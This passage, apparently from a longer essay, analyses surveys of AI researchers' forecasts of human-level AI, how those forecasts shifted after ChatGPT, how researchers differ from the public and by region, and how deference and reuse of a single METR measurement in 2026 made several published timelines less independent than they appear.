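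Hype can be a legitimate reason to expect HLMI sooner, because it attracts investment that pays for computers and researchers. In 2016, AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much research funding. The median of 68 answers was 40% less. Researchers who believe funding speeds progress should shorten their timelines when investment rises and lengthen them when they expect it to fall, even if they think the investors are mistaken about what AI can do. Earlier dates in a survey taken after a wave of enthusiasm could therefore reflect this reasoning rather than a change of mood.

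### How researchers differ from the public

Researchers and the public have similar expectations on some questions, as they would if a single public mood determined everyone's expectations. In the May 2024 survey on subjective experience, both the researchers and a representative sample of US adults gave 2050 as the median year by which AI systems would have a 50% chance of having experiences. The researchers put the chance by 2034 at 25% and the public at 30%. After combining the question formats, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' forecasts.

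This might be because researchers and the public had absorbed the same ideas from films and the news. It might also be because nobody knows how to detect experience in a machine, so technical knowledge gives researchers little advantage. People who have no idea when something will happen also tend to choose round numbers. The researchers' median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2030, 2050 and 2100, which suggests that many people in both groups may have picked 2050 only because it is a round number.

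Experts and the public diverge on questions closer to the experts' work. The widest gaps come from Sacher and colleagues' study of Anthropic's staff. Besides the gap over a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (91% of staff against 39% of US adults), the team found that over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of that second gap must reflect differences in their jobs, since AI can already do more of a programmer's work than a nurse's.

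*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, adds that the team surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today but disagreed mainly about the future. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

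A mood that staff share with the whole country cannot explain a gap of 52 percentage points. Staff may expect faster progress because of what they know, whom they work with or who applies for the job. If the company has its own mood, that would still be a source of shared error, but only among people who work there. The study also covered staff in general, not only researchers, so it may be weak evidence about the academics who make up much of ESPAI's sample.

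However, a gap between two groups does not rule out that the same influence affected both. If a year of exciting news had raised each group's figure by ten points, from 81% to 91% among staff and from 29% to 39% among the public, the gap would have stayed at 52 points.

In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of AI researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public. Less than 1% of researchers thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But researchers and the public chose the same top three negative impacts: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime.

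Researchers and the public might agree about harms because both read about them in the news, or because these harms are already visible to anyone who uses the internet. Both groups also chose from a list of possible harms taken from the survey of the public, which makes agreement more likely. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered about a year after the public did, although UK-based researchers did not differ markedly from the rest.

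### How researchers differ by region

AI researchers' forecasts also differ, most clearly by where they took their first degree. In the 2016 ESPAI, those who had studied in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until HLMI, while those who had studied in North America gave 74 years. The 2023 survey reported an eleven-year gap between Asia and all other regions combined, so that figure does not show how much the difference between Asia and North America has narrowed. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference between Asia and North America in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

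The difference between the two regions counts somewhat against the idea that one worldwide mood determines researchers' timelines. But shared evidence has not removed the difference either, even though researchers from both regions publish at the same conferences, read the same papers and use many of the same models.

The survey does not show where the difference comes from. Researchers who grew up with more hopeful coverage of technology may have stayed more hopeful after moving abroad, in which case the press would have influenced their timelines long before they took the survey. Researchers from different regions may also work on different problems or interpret the question differently. If regional press or culture is responsible, researchers from the same region share errors, which cancel out only if the regions err in opposite directions.

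Such influences would still account for only a small part of the disagreement among researchers. In 2023, 39% of those whose region was known had studied in Asia. If researchers' forecast dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, an eleven-year gap between this group and the other 61% contributes 0.39 × 0.61 × 11², or about 29, to a total variance of 400. Where people studied would then explain about 7% of the variation, and the rest would be disagreement within each group.

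## How researchers' forecasts moved as public attention to AI grew

ESPAI has surveyed AI researchers with nearly the same questions since 2016, so its results can show whether their forecasts moved as public attention to AI grew. The combined forecast for HLMI was still 2060 in the summer of 2022. By October 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of daily news, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But ChatGPT was also strong evidence of what AI could do, so shared evidence and social influence could each explain the timing. Comparing the forecasts that moved with those that did not is more informative.

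### The record since 2016

The table gives the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues report for three surveys. For FAOL in 2016, their text gives 2136 instead of 2138.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

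According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions stayed the same, so differences in the questions are unlikely to explain the changes in the forecasts.

The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved more than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it is less reliable because only 202 people gave one in 2022. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, leaving it 22 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. For both milestones, the date for a 10% chance was slightly later in 2023 than in 2016.

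AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) pointed out that the HLMI forecast had fallen from 45 years away in 2016 to 37 years away in 2022, although the forecast date had hardly changed. (The post gave the date as 2059, which later became 2060.) Six years of that eight-year drop came from the time that passed between the surveys. If researchers had still answered "45 years" in 2022, the date would have moved to 2067.

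A 2019 survey fits the same pattern. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a lower bar than HLMI. The 289 usable forecasts, when combined, gave a 50% chance by 2060. The team also used a different method to combine forecasts, which gave 2058 instead of 2061 when applied to the 2016 data. The choice of method can therefore shift a headline date by two or three years, but a shift of 13 years is much harder to explain that way.

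Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. This group's combined forecast on the original HLMI question moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57, while AI was improving. The change was not statistically significant in so small a group, so it may not be real.

Researchers revised other forecasts during those years, even though their forecast for human-level AI stayed the same. They moved up their date for an AI-written *New York Times* best seller from 2059 to 2034, which the team thought might reflect advances in language models.

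The headline of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, "sooner than we thought", gives a direction but no year, so the table stops at 2023. A forum post about Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data was titled *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. Both headlines can be right, because Adamczewski got his later date by pooling the HLMI and FAOL forecasts and taking the median. But a researcher who saw only one headline would get a very different idea of what the field believes, depending on which one it was.

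Forecasts elsewhere kept getting earlier after 2023. Grace and colleagues note that on Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, the median date for a first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users are not a sample of AI researchers, and the question differs from ESPAI's.

### Events and press coverage between the surveys

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. Several larger models followed before the survey of summer 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and the more capable GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that put the risk of extinction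 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2023 survey opened in October.

Lilla Vicsek of Corvinus University and her colleagues examined how the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* covered AI in the year before generative AI took off. According to theGeek's *Media Hype and Media Backlash Shape AI's Future*, most of the articles were restrained and often skeptical, stressing AI's limits and broken promises. They seldom discussed artificial general intelligence, and mostly treated it as an exaggerated vision when they did. Vicsek says that media attention to AI was already rising again when ChatGPT appeared, and that generative AI was technically advanced well before 2022 but received little coverage.

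If the press influences researchers, it could have made the 2022 date too late, in addition to the usual worry that excited coverage made the 2023 date too early. Researchers who answered in the summer of 2022 had been reading articles that treated human-level AI as far-fetched. Part of the 13-year change might then come from the end of that skeptical coverage's influence, as well as from the excited coverage that followed.

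The contrast between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is the best argument that attention mattered. Both were striking technical advances, but GPT-3 got limited coverage, and the forecast date for HLMI in 2022 was about where it had been in 2016 and 2019. After ChatGPT, which got enormous coverage, the date moved by 13 years. Researchers could have read about GPT-3 in 2020 without newspapers, so if evidence alone drove their forecasts, one might expect some effect by 2022.

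However, a forecast should change only when progress is faster or slower than expected. If researchers in 2016 expected something like GPT-3 by 2020, its arrival gave them no reason to change their date, and a forecast would stay at 2060 for six years if progress went as expected. GPT-4 was also much more capable than GPT-3, and far more researchers could try ChatGPT for themselves. The comparison therefore makes it more plausible that attention affected forecasts, but it cannot show by how much.

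### How much a change of respondents could explain

Different people answered each survey, so selection might explain some of the change. In 2023, respondents from the two original venues and those from the four new ones gave almost the same HLMI date. Their FAOL dates differed by about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year change.

The change cannot have come from people joining the field because of ChatGPT either. The 2023 survey went to people who had published at a leading venue in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in the last five weeks of that year, so almost everyone invited was already doing AI research before the publicity began.

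A different mix of regions can't explain the change either. Even if none of the 2022 respondents had studied in Asia and all of the 2023 respondents had, the regional gap described earlier would have moved the date by only about 11 years, and the real change in the mix must have been far smaller.

The publicity may also have changed who replied. The invitations described the topic vaguely, but they linked to past surveys, which had received a lot of press coverage. People who had become excited about fast progress might have been more likely to open the email. Respondents were also more likely to finish the survey in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%).

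A rough calculation suggests that this kind of selection would have to be very strong. Suppose half of all researchers expect HLMI in 2040 and half in 2080, so a representative sample averages 2060. For the average to be 2047, about 82% of respondents would have to come from the 2040 group, so its members would have to be nearly five times as likely to reply as those in the 2080 group. The largest gaps that Grace and colleagues found between respondents and non-respondents were much smaller. Although those gaps were in traits such as gender and employer, not opinions, it seems likely that most of the change came from researchers thinking differently in 2023.

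### Which forecasts moved most

Among people who filled in years, the shifts toward earlier dates for HLMI and FAOL between 2022 and 2023 are very unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested them with Yuen's test, which drops the highest and lowest answers before comparing averages. Otherwise a few extreme answers would dominate the averages, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data. HLMI was 12.5 years nearer in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years, and FAOL was 37.5 years nearer, with an interval from 13 to 62.

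These answers are given in years from the time of the survey, and the two surveys were about 1.3 years apart. Even if the predicted date of a milestone had stayed the same, the answer would have dropped by about 1.3 years, which matters little for HLMI but a great deal for near-term tasks.

ESPAI asked about the same 32 tasks in both years. Forecasts for language tasks should have moved most if researchers were learning from language models' new abilities, while a general mood that raised all their expectations should also have moved forecasts for folding laundry or playing video games. The table below groups the tasks roughly by subject and averages the differences that the team published for each task.

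| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average years nearer | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, code and conversation | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Speech and music | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 years earlier |
| Mathematics | 2 | 1.4 | 0.1 years earlier |
| Robots | 3 | 1.3 | none |
| Games | 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 years later |
| Images, sorting and physics | 5 | 0.1 | 1.2 years later |

The pattern fits better with researchers learning about specific abilities than with a change in general mood. The 15 tasks involving language or sound came 2.6 years nearer on average, compared with 0.8 years for the other 17. That gap is about three and a half times its standard error, although grouping results after seeing them makes it easier to find a pattern. Writing a best-selling novel moved the most, coming 6.1 years nearer, and is the only one of the 32 tasks whose date clearly moved earlier after allowing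 for the time that had passed.

Some exceptions arose because respondents could not give a date in the past. If they thought AI could already do a task, or would master it within a year or two, their forecast could hardly come any nearer. The forecast for writing high school history essays came only 1.2 years nearer, although ChatGPT became famous for writing them. The same limit applies to Angry Birds and poker, so the change for games looks smaller than it might otherwise have been. It does not explain why the forecasts for building LEGO sets and folding laundry did not move.

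The forecasts for occupations were just as uneven. Full automation came 21.8 years nearer for AI research, 3.5 years nearer for retail sales, and no nearer for truck driving. If researchers in 2022 still expected truck drivers to be replaceable in about ten years, roughly the answer given in 2016, a mood that shortened every forecast by a third would have brought the date about four years nearer. The confidence interval for the change in the truck-driving forecast ends at 2.4 years, so a uniform effect of that size does not fit.

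However, this comparison cannot distinguish researchers who tested ChatGPT from those who only read about it. Newspapers in 2023 wrote mostly about chatbots, not trucks or laundry robots, so researchers who relied entirely on the news would also have changed their forecasts for language tasks most. The pattern does count against a general enthusiasm for AI that shifted forecasts for all tasks alike.

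### Why HLMI moved more than the tasks

With both answer formats combined, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. It seems odd that the date for doing everything moved so much further than the dates for particular tasks. The HLMI question is vaguer, so the answers to it may simply reflect the public mood.

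Much of the contrast disappears when one compares proportional changes. The forecast for HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, and the forecast for FAOL from 142 to 93. Both fell by 35%, although the FAOL forecast moved by 48 years in absolute terms. The forecast for a near-term task that is only ten years away cannot move 13 years closer.

Suppose the average task was ten years away in 2022. This is only a guess, but in 2023 researchers expected 33 of the 39 tasks on that year's list to be feasible within ten years.

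1. The 1.3 years between the surveys would have brought the average task to 8.7 years away without any change of mind.
2. The date also moved 1.0 year earlier, which left the task 7.7 years away. This is 11% less than 8.7.
3. HLMI would have come to 35.7 years away without any change of mind, but respondents put it 24 years away, which is 33% less.

On this reckoning, opinion about HLMI shifted about three times as much as opinion about the tasks, not 13 times.

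One explanation for the remaining difference is that researchers learned something about AI in general from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which could write essays, explain jokes and produce working code without separate training for each task. Someone who had thought that human-level AI would need a different breakthrough for each kind of task might reasonably bring their HLMI forecast forward by decades, while still thinking that automating laundry depends on better robot hands. Forecasts for automating AI research would move a long way for a similar reason.

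The other explanation is that people have less evidence to guide their forecasts of the distant future. A researcher can check a forecast about Python code against this year's models, but almost any date for HLMI can seem reasonable, so talk and headlines have more effect on it. This explanation fits the earlier finding that answers about distant milestones vary most with the format of the question. It fits the years from 2016 to 2019 less well, since forecasts for AI writing a best-selling novel moved a long way then and forecasts for human-level AI did not. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the published averages do not show how much each contributed.

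### Whether researchers also took on the public's worries

Much of the publicity in 2023 was about danger. Both open letters warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and their signatories included some of the field's most respected people. If researchers had absorbed the news uncritically, their answers about catastrophe should have become more pessimistic.

Surveyed researchers became slightly less pessimistic between 2022 and 2023. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. The average probability given to such an outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority hardly changed, from 68% to 70%. The median answers about whether high-level machine intelligence would lead to an explosion of further progress did not change.

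This is some of the best evidence that researchers do not simply repeat what is in the news, but it has two weaknesses. More than a quarter of the 2022 respondents dropped out before the end, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about outcomes, so those who remained may have been unusually interested in the subject. Researchers might also have reacted against the letters, which many of their colleagues criticized. In that case the publicity influenced them, but in the opposite direction from what the letter writers wanted.

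Another set of ESPAI answers, however, counts a little against personal experience as the main cause. The survey asks researchers whether progress in their own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time there. If they had brought their HLMI dates forward because of what they saw in their own work, more of them should have reported that progress was speeding up. The share who did rose only from 56% to 60%, and it had been higher in 2016, at 67%, when the HLMI date was 2061. This evidence is weak because, for someone with the median five years in an area, the second half covers two and a half years, and ChatGPT had existed for less than one of them.

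### Dividing respondents by how much they had thought

If public attention caused the change, the HLMI date should have moved furthest among those who had thought least about it. Researchers could test this using ESPAI's question about prior thought, and anonymized data from the 2023 survey are public. Adamczewski's code is also open for anyone to use, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the December 2024 AI Impacts post announcing his report.

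Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Grace and colleagues divided respondents by how much they had already thought about the subject when analyzing views on how good or bad HLMI would be, but not when analyzing forecasts of its date. An analyst would have to compare the change in forecast dates from 2022 to 2023 among respondents who had thought a little with the change among those who had thought a lot.

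The 2022 sample is too small for more than a crude test. The estimate that HLMI came 12.5 years nearer has a standard error of about 2.5 years. If the respondents were split in half, the standard error would be about 3.6 years for each half's estimate and about 5 years for the difference between them. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 years, for example if HLMI came 5.5 years nearer in the forecasts of people who had thought a lot and 19.5 years nearer in the others'. Including the people who answered in probabilities would make the test somewhat more sensitive.

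If forecasts changed more among researchers who had thought less about HLMI, the cause could be either public attention or what ChatGPT could do. Researchers who had thought a great deal about HLMI had probably followed GPT-3 and its successors closely, so they learned less from ChatGPT. People who had paid little attention to language models had more to learn, and their forecasts should have changed more even if they ignored the press and judged only by the system's abilities. An equal change in both groups would be more informative, because it would count against the idea that public attention mainly influenced people who had no view of their own.

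### Following the same people

Asking the same people repeatedly removes much of the uncertainty about who replied. It also measures change more precisely, because a person who gives a late date in one survey will tend to give a late date in the next, and this lasting difference between people drops out when one subtracts the first answer from the second. If answers have a standard deviation of s, and each person's two answers have a correlation of k, then for n people

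variance of the average change = 2s²(1 − k)/n.

The correlation between answers in the two survey rounds, k, is zero when each round samples different people. If k were 0.7, an invented figure, surveying the same 300 people twice would measure a change as precisely as surveying two separate samples of 1,000 each.

The weakness of panels is that people drop out. After just over three years, Zhang and colleagues got only 49 usable pairs of answers from 352 people. Those who replied again also differed from those who did not, with 14% having taken their first degree in Asia compared with 29%.

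The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger effort of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its 2025 results, cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". The experts disagreed widely about particular achievements. A quarter of them gave AI a chance of around 81% or more of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it around 30% or less.

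Such answers give a baseline for each person, which ESPAI lacks. If the average later rises, an analyst can see whether nearly everyone moved by a similar amount or whether the doubters moved toward the rest. The analyst can also check whether the experts who were most accurate on earlier questions moved less than the others, as the more accurate people did in Becker's experiments.

A panel alone does not separate the effects of evidence and publicity on forecasts, because the two often arrive together. For example, experts who shorten their timelines after AI proves a famous theorem may be responding to the proof, the coverage of it, or both, as they may have been after ChatGPT's release.

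Events that bring publicity without any new AI capability are more useful for this purpose. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 described no new system but made news around the world. If a panel had answered the HLMI question the week before and again the week after, any change common to its members would have been hard to attribute to progress in AI. A technical advance that specialists noticed but newspapers ignored would allow the opposite test. Both tests need surveys weeks apart, but the two ESPAI surveys on either side of ChatGPT were more than a year apart.

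## Deference among forecasters and the reuse of a few sources

People who publish AI timelines read one another's forecasts, quote them and sometimes adopt them. Deference, or adopting someone's estimate wholly or in part because one trusts that person, can be a sensible way to save time. But because of it, ten published timelines may reflect far fewer than ten separate judgements. The most direct evidence on how often people defer comes from internet forums about AI risk, and most of their users are not the academics who answer ESPAI.

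### Whom forecasters say they follow

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a timeline have worked it out themselves. They hear similar dates from many acquaintances and treat each as a separate judgement, although the dates may all come from perhaps ten people. In that case, the discussion would effectively have no more than ten experts. Clarke worried that people in such a community would become too confident in their dates, and that those who talk to each other most would converge without good reason.

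To learn who these people were, Clarke ran a survey in October 2022 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where users discuss AI risk. Anyone could take part, and 91 people did. They ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and could include themselves.

The respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra had written a long report estimating when computers would be powerful enough to train an AI that transforms the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Weighting first choices more heavily than second and third choices changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

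Even this short list may overstate the number of separate sources. Clarke and a colleague also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group, named after the funder Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in another. Grace and colleagues compare their survey's date of 2047 with several other forecasts, including 2040 from Cotra and 2060 from Karnofsky. By Clarke's grouping, these two forecasts are not fully independent of each other as checks on the survey, although the 20 years between them show that people with similar assumptions can still disagree.

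The survey probably missed a good deal of indirect deference. Someone who named a friend counted as following the friend, even if the friend was following Cotra. Respondents may also have liked to think that they reasoned for themselves. One later suspected that their claimed "inside view" was really a mixture of intuition and other people's beliefs. This respondent traced the view to published estimates by Cotra (2040 and 2050) and Kokotajlo (five to seven years). The respondent had absorbed both from the general mood of the community, and would have given them less weight if seeing them for the first time.

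Clarke did not ask how much weight respondents gave to each person, so the tally cannot show how far anyone's date moved. It also shows little about AI researchers in general. The 91 respondents volunteered and were interested enough in timelines to read forum posts about them, while few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about the subject. Many machine learning researchers may never have heard of Cotra or Kokotajlo. They may follow a famous scientist or the head of their laboratory instead, but no survey seems to have asked. If most of a field did follow one person, its average would move toward that person's guess whether or not the guess was good, as happened in Becker's star networks.

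### Giving two estimates instead of one

As a remedy, Clarke proposes that people say whom they are deferring to whenever they give a timeline. In a stricter version, they would give two estimates, first their independent impression, which is based on their own reasoning before allowing for others' opinions, and then the estimate they would act on after adjusting for those opinions. Ana might report that her independent impression is 2060, but that she is planning for 2045 because forecasters she trusts expect HLMI sooner.

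The case for keeping the two apart is that deference can make each person more accurate while making the group's average less informative. Suppose 100 forecasters are each typically off by 20 years, with independent errors, and Ben, a well-known forecaster outside the group, is typically off by 15 years. The table shows what happens if everyone in the group gives Ben's date the same weight.

| Weight given to Ben's date | Typical error of each forecaster | Typical error of the group's average |
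|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 2 years |
| Half | 12.5 years | 7.6 years |
| All | 15 years | 15 years |

Giving Ben half the weight is the best of these three options for a forecaster who has to make a decision alone. But if everyone publishes only that adjusted date, the error of the average grows almost fourfold, because every answer now includes Ben's error. If they also publish their independent impressions, an analyst can average those and bring the error back down to two years. The real gain would be smaller, since forecasters who have never heard of Ben still share other errors.

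One of Clarke's readers reported hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said they had heard it from smart people they trusted, some of whom had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. The people who deferred had been right to do so, but anyone who treated their predictions as independent would have counted much the same judgement repeatedly.

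The most serious of several objections to the remedy is that people cannot easily tell whether an argument convinced them or they simply trusted the person making it. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may think the reasons were persuasive when it was mostly the speaker's reputation that persuaded them. The listener may also hear only one side, since the speaker may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them. After a few months of conversation, people also tend to lose track of the difference between their own estimate and the adjusted one.

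Clarke's definition also lets an independent impression include other people's arguments, as long as one finds them convincing. This is reasonable, because nobody should have to ignore a good argument. But it means the remedy removes only the shared error that comes from trusting other people's conclusions, and leaves the error that comes from shared arguments.

Most people also don't have time to form an impression. Clarke answers that they can say they have no view of their own and name the person they follow. That seems right, and an ESPAI question along these lines would take respondents only a few seconds. An analyst could then check whether respondents who named someone else gave different dates from those who didn't.

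People can also be influenced by those they distrust, and asking only whom they defer to would miss this. One reader called it anti-deference, and gave the example of forum users who hear Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, say that these methods cannot lead to AGI. If nobody around them takes Marcus seriously, they may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. Researchers who move their forecasts later because they dislike a company's boasts would be making the opposite mistake.

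### Selection and social pressure

In January 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued that the AI risk community's confidence rests partly on selection and social pressure. He was mainly criticizing very high estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but the argument also applies to short timelines. People who find the case for imminent, dangerous AI convincing tend to join the community and develop the case further, while most who find it weak move on and few spend months writing a rebuttal. A newcomer therefore encounters many polished arguments on one side and has social reasons to accept them.

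The discussion of Sempere's essay included a small example of how claims about expert opinion can spread. A career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours stated that many experts "now" thought current methods could lead to transformative AI. One reader asked for evidence that the number was growing, and a senior person at Anthropic vouched for the claim without giving any. The guide's author explained that the claim was based on the ESPAI results, the assumptions of older AI books, and conversations with people in the field, and accepted that such conversations might suffer from selection bias. The claim may well have been true, but the guide's readers could not have known how few sources it had.

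Defenders of short timelines can reply that their arguments and models are public. Anyone who thinks that Cotra's report overestimates the growth of computing power can change the number and see how the date changes. Social pressure may explain why people started to believe something, but the argument for it can still be sound. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses short timelines because of who holds them. It is a weaker defense of treating the number of believers as evidence, because public models help only if people check them, and most people who repeat a date will not have done so.

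The record since then also counts against the idea that social pressure had made timelines much too short. One participant in the same discussion noted that surveys of AI researchers had kept producing dates around 2060, while people on the forums seemed to expect AI sooner and sooner. Another replied that the surveys were too imprecise to show a real gap. In 2023, the ESPAI date moved 13 years earlier, toward the forums' view, and Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the 18 months before October 2026. This is evidence about the accuracy of the community's timelines, not their independence, because a community can be right for poor reasons.

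### From one measurement to several forecasts

A recent example shows how a single source can move several forecasts within two weeks.

1. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.
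2. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The news agency AP (2026) reported the estimate the same day.
3. On November 6, Cotra, who now works at METR but was not part of the team, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.
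4. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published its update, with 2027 as the likely arrival date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected such AI soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.
5. On November 19, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The forecasting group Sentinel had by then moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

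Cotra and Kokotajlo, two of the people whom forum users most often followed in 2022, appear again here. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for comments on her post, which came out four days before theirs.

METR, Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Sentinel had only one new measurement among them, METR's, though a newspaper reader could easily count them as four experts who had each concluded that AI was coming sooner. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call METR's report the biggest single reason for their change. Cotra's post discusses that report, and she had not seen the parts that Anthropic removed. Sentinel may have had other reasons for moving its date, but it did so in the same weeks.

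The AI Futures Project did much of its own work, so there is still more than one independent judgement. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then forecast the date in several ways. One method extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI can do, and another extends people's own reports of how much AI helps them. The simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team also ran its existing model of AI progress, kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027.

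These methods use some separate evidence, but they rely heavily on one company, and the last one starts from METR's estimate of the acceleration. Lorica notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. If 1.4 is the better figure, the same calculation puts the speedup due to AI at only 1.3-fold.

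Miscounting the sources can greatly change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to AI replacing the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and thinks METR's finding is three times as likely if that will happen as if it won't. The finding should raise the reader's estimate to 43%. If the reader counts the AI Futures Project and Sentinel as two more independent findings of the same strength, the estimate rises to 87%. If each group's own checks and models instead justify multiplying the odds by only 1.2, the estimate should rise to 52%.

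The forecasters were not necessarily wrong to move together. In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, a speedup this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. A forecaster who doesn't respond to a result that surprising is ignoring evidence, and would be just as wrong to ignore a report that progress had stalled. When several careful people learn of the same good measurement, their forecasts should move in the same direction at the same time.

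Forecasters who rely on METR's measurement of the acceleration cannot confirm it by agreeing with each other. Outsiders can inspect the AI Futures Project's extrapolations but not all of the evidence behind the measurement, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what the team found most informative. Any error in the measurement would shift all the forecasts that rely on it, making them too early if METR overestimated the acceleration and too late if it underestimated it.

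Forecasters could show this dependence by publishing separate dates for different assumptions, such as a twofold and a 1.4-fold acceleration. Readers could then see how much each forecast depends on METR's number. If a later study revised that number, they would not need to wait for each group to publish again.

### How survey results reach later respondents

Surveys can enter such a loop too. The press reports researchers' answers, other researchers read the coverage, and some of them answer the next survey. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the first ESPAI was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. The 80,000 Hours guide is an example of another route. Its claim about experts reached people who were choosing a career, some of whom may since have become AI researchers.

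The organizers also gave new respondents links to earlier results. The 2022 invitation linked to the Google Scholar page for the 2016 survey, and the 2023 invitation linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper and a web page about the 2022 survey. AI Impacts defends these links by arguing that the pages do not draw attention to extinction, so they should not have attracted people who worry about it. This is a fair defense of the answers about risk. But the 2016 abstract is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, so anyone who clicked on it saw other researchers' timelines shortly before giving their own.

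If the links in the invitation had any effect, they would have made the 2023 survey's date for HLMI later, because the earlier surveys had given 2061 and 2060, compared with 2047 in 2023. If a tenth of respondents opened a link and gave the older date a fifth of the weight in their answers, the average would have been about three months earlier without the links. The true effect was probably no larger, since few people click on links in an invitation and some who did may have ignored what they read.

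Press coverage could matter more, because researchers may remember a headline without opening any link. If half of the respondents knew the older date and gave it a fifth of the weight in their forecasts, the average would have been about 1.4 years earlier without it. That effect is small next to the 13-year change and can't explain it, because it would have made forecasts later, not earlier. Publicity for the 2047 date could since have pulled later respondents toward it from either side. If so, the survey would respond slowly to new evidence, because each published result would pull the next one toward it.

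People who had answered before might also have remembered the results or repeated their old answers. At most 1,090 people took the 2016 or 2022 survey, so even if all of them had answered again in 2023, they would have made up only 39% of respondents. The real share must have been much lower, because in 2022 the organizers wrote to a random half of the authors at two conferences, and those who replied would have had to publish at a leading venue again the next year, receive another invitation and accept it. AI Impacts presumes that some people remembered the survey but gives no number.

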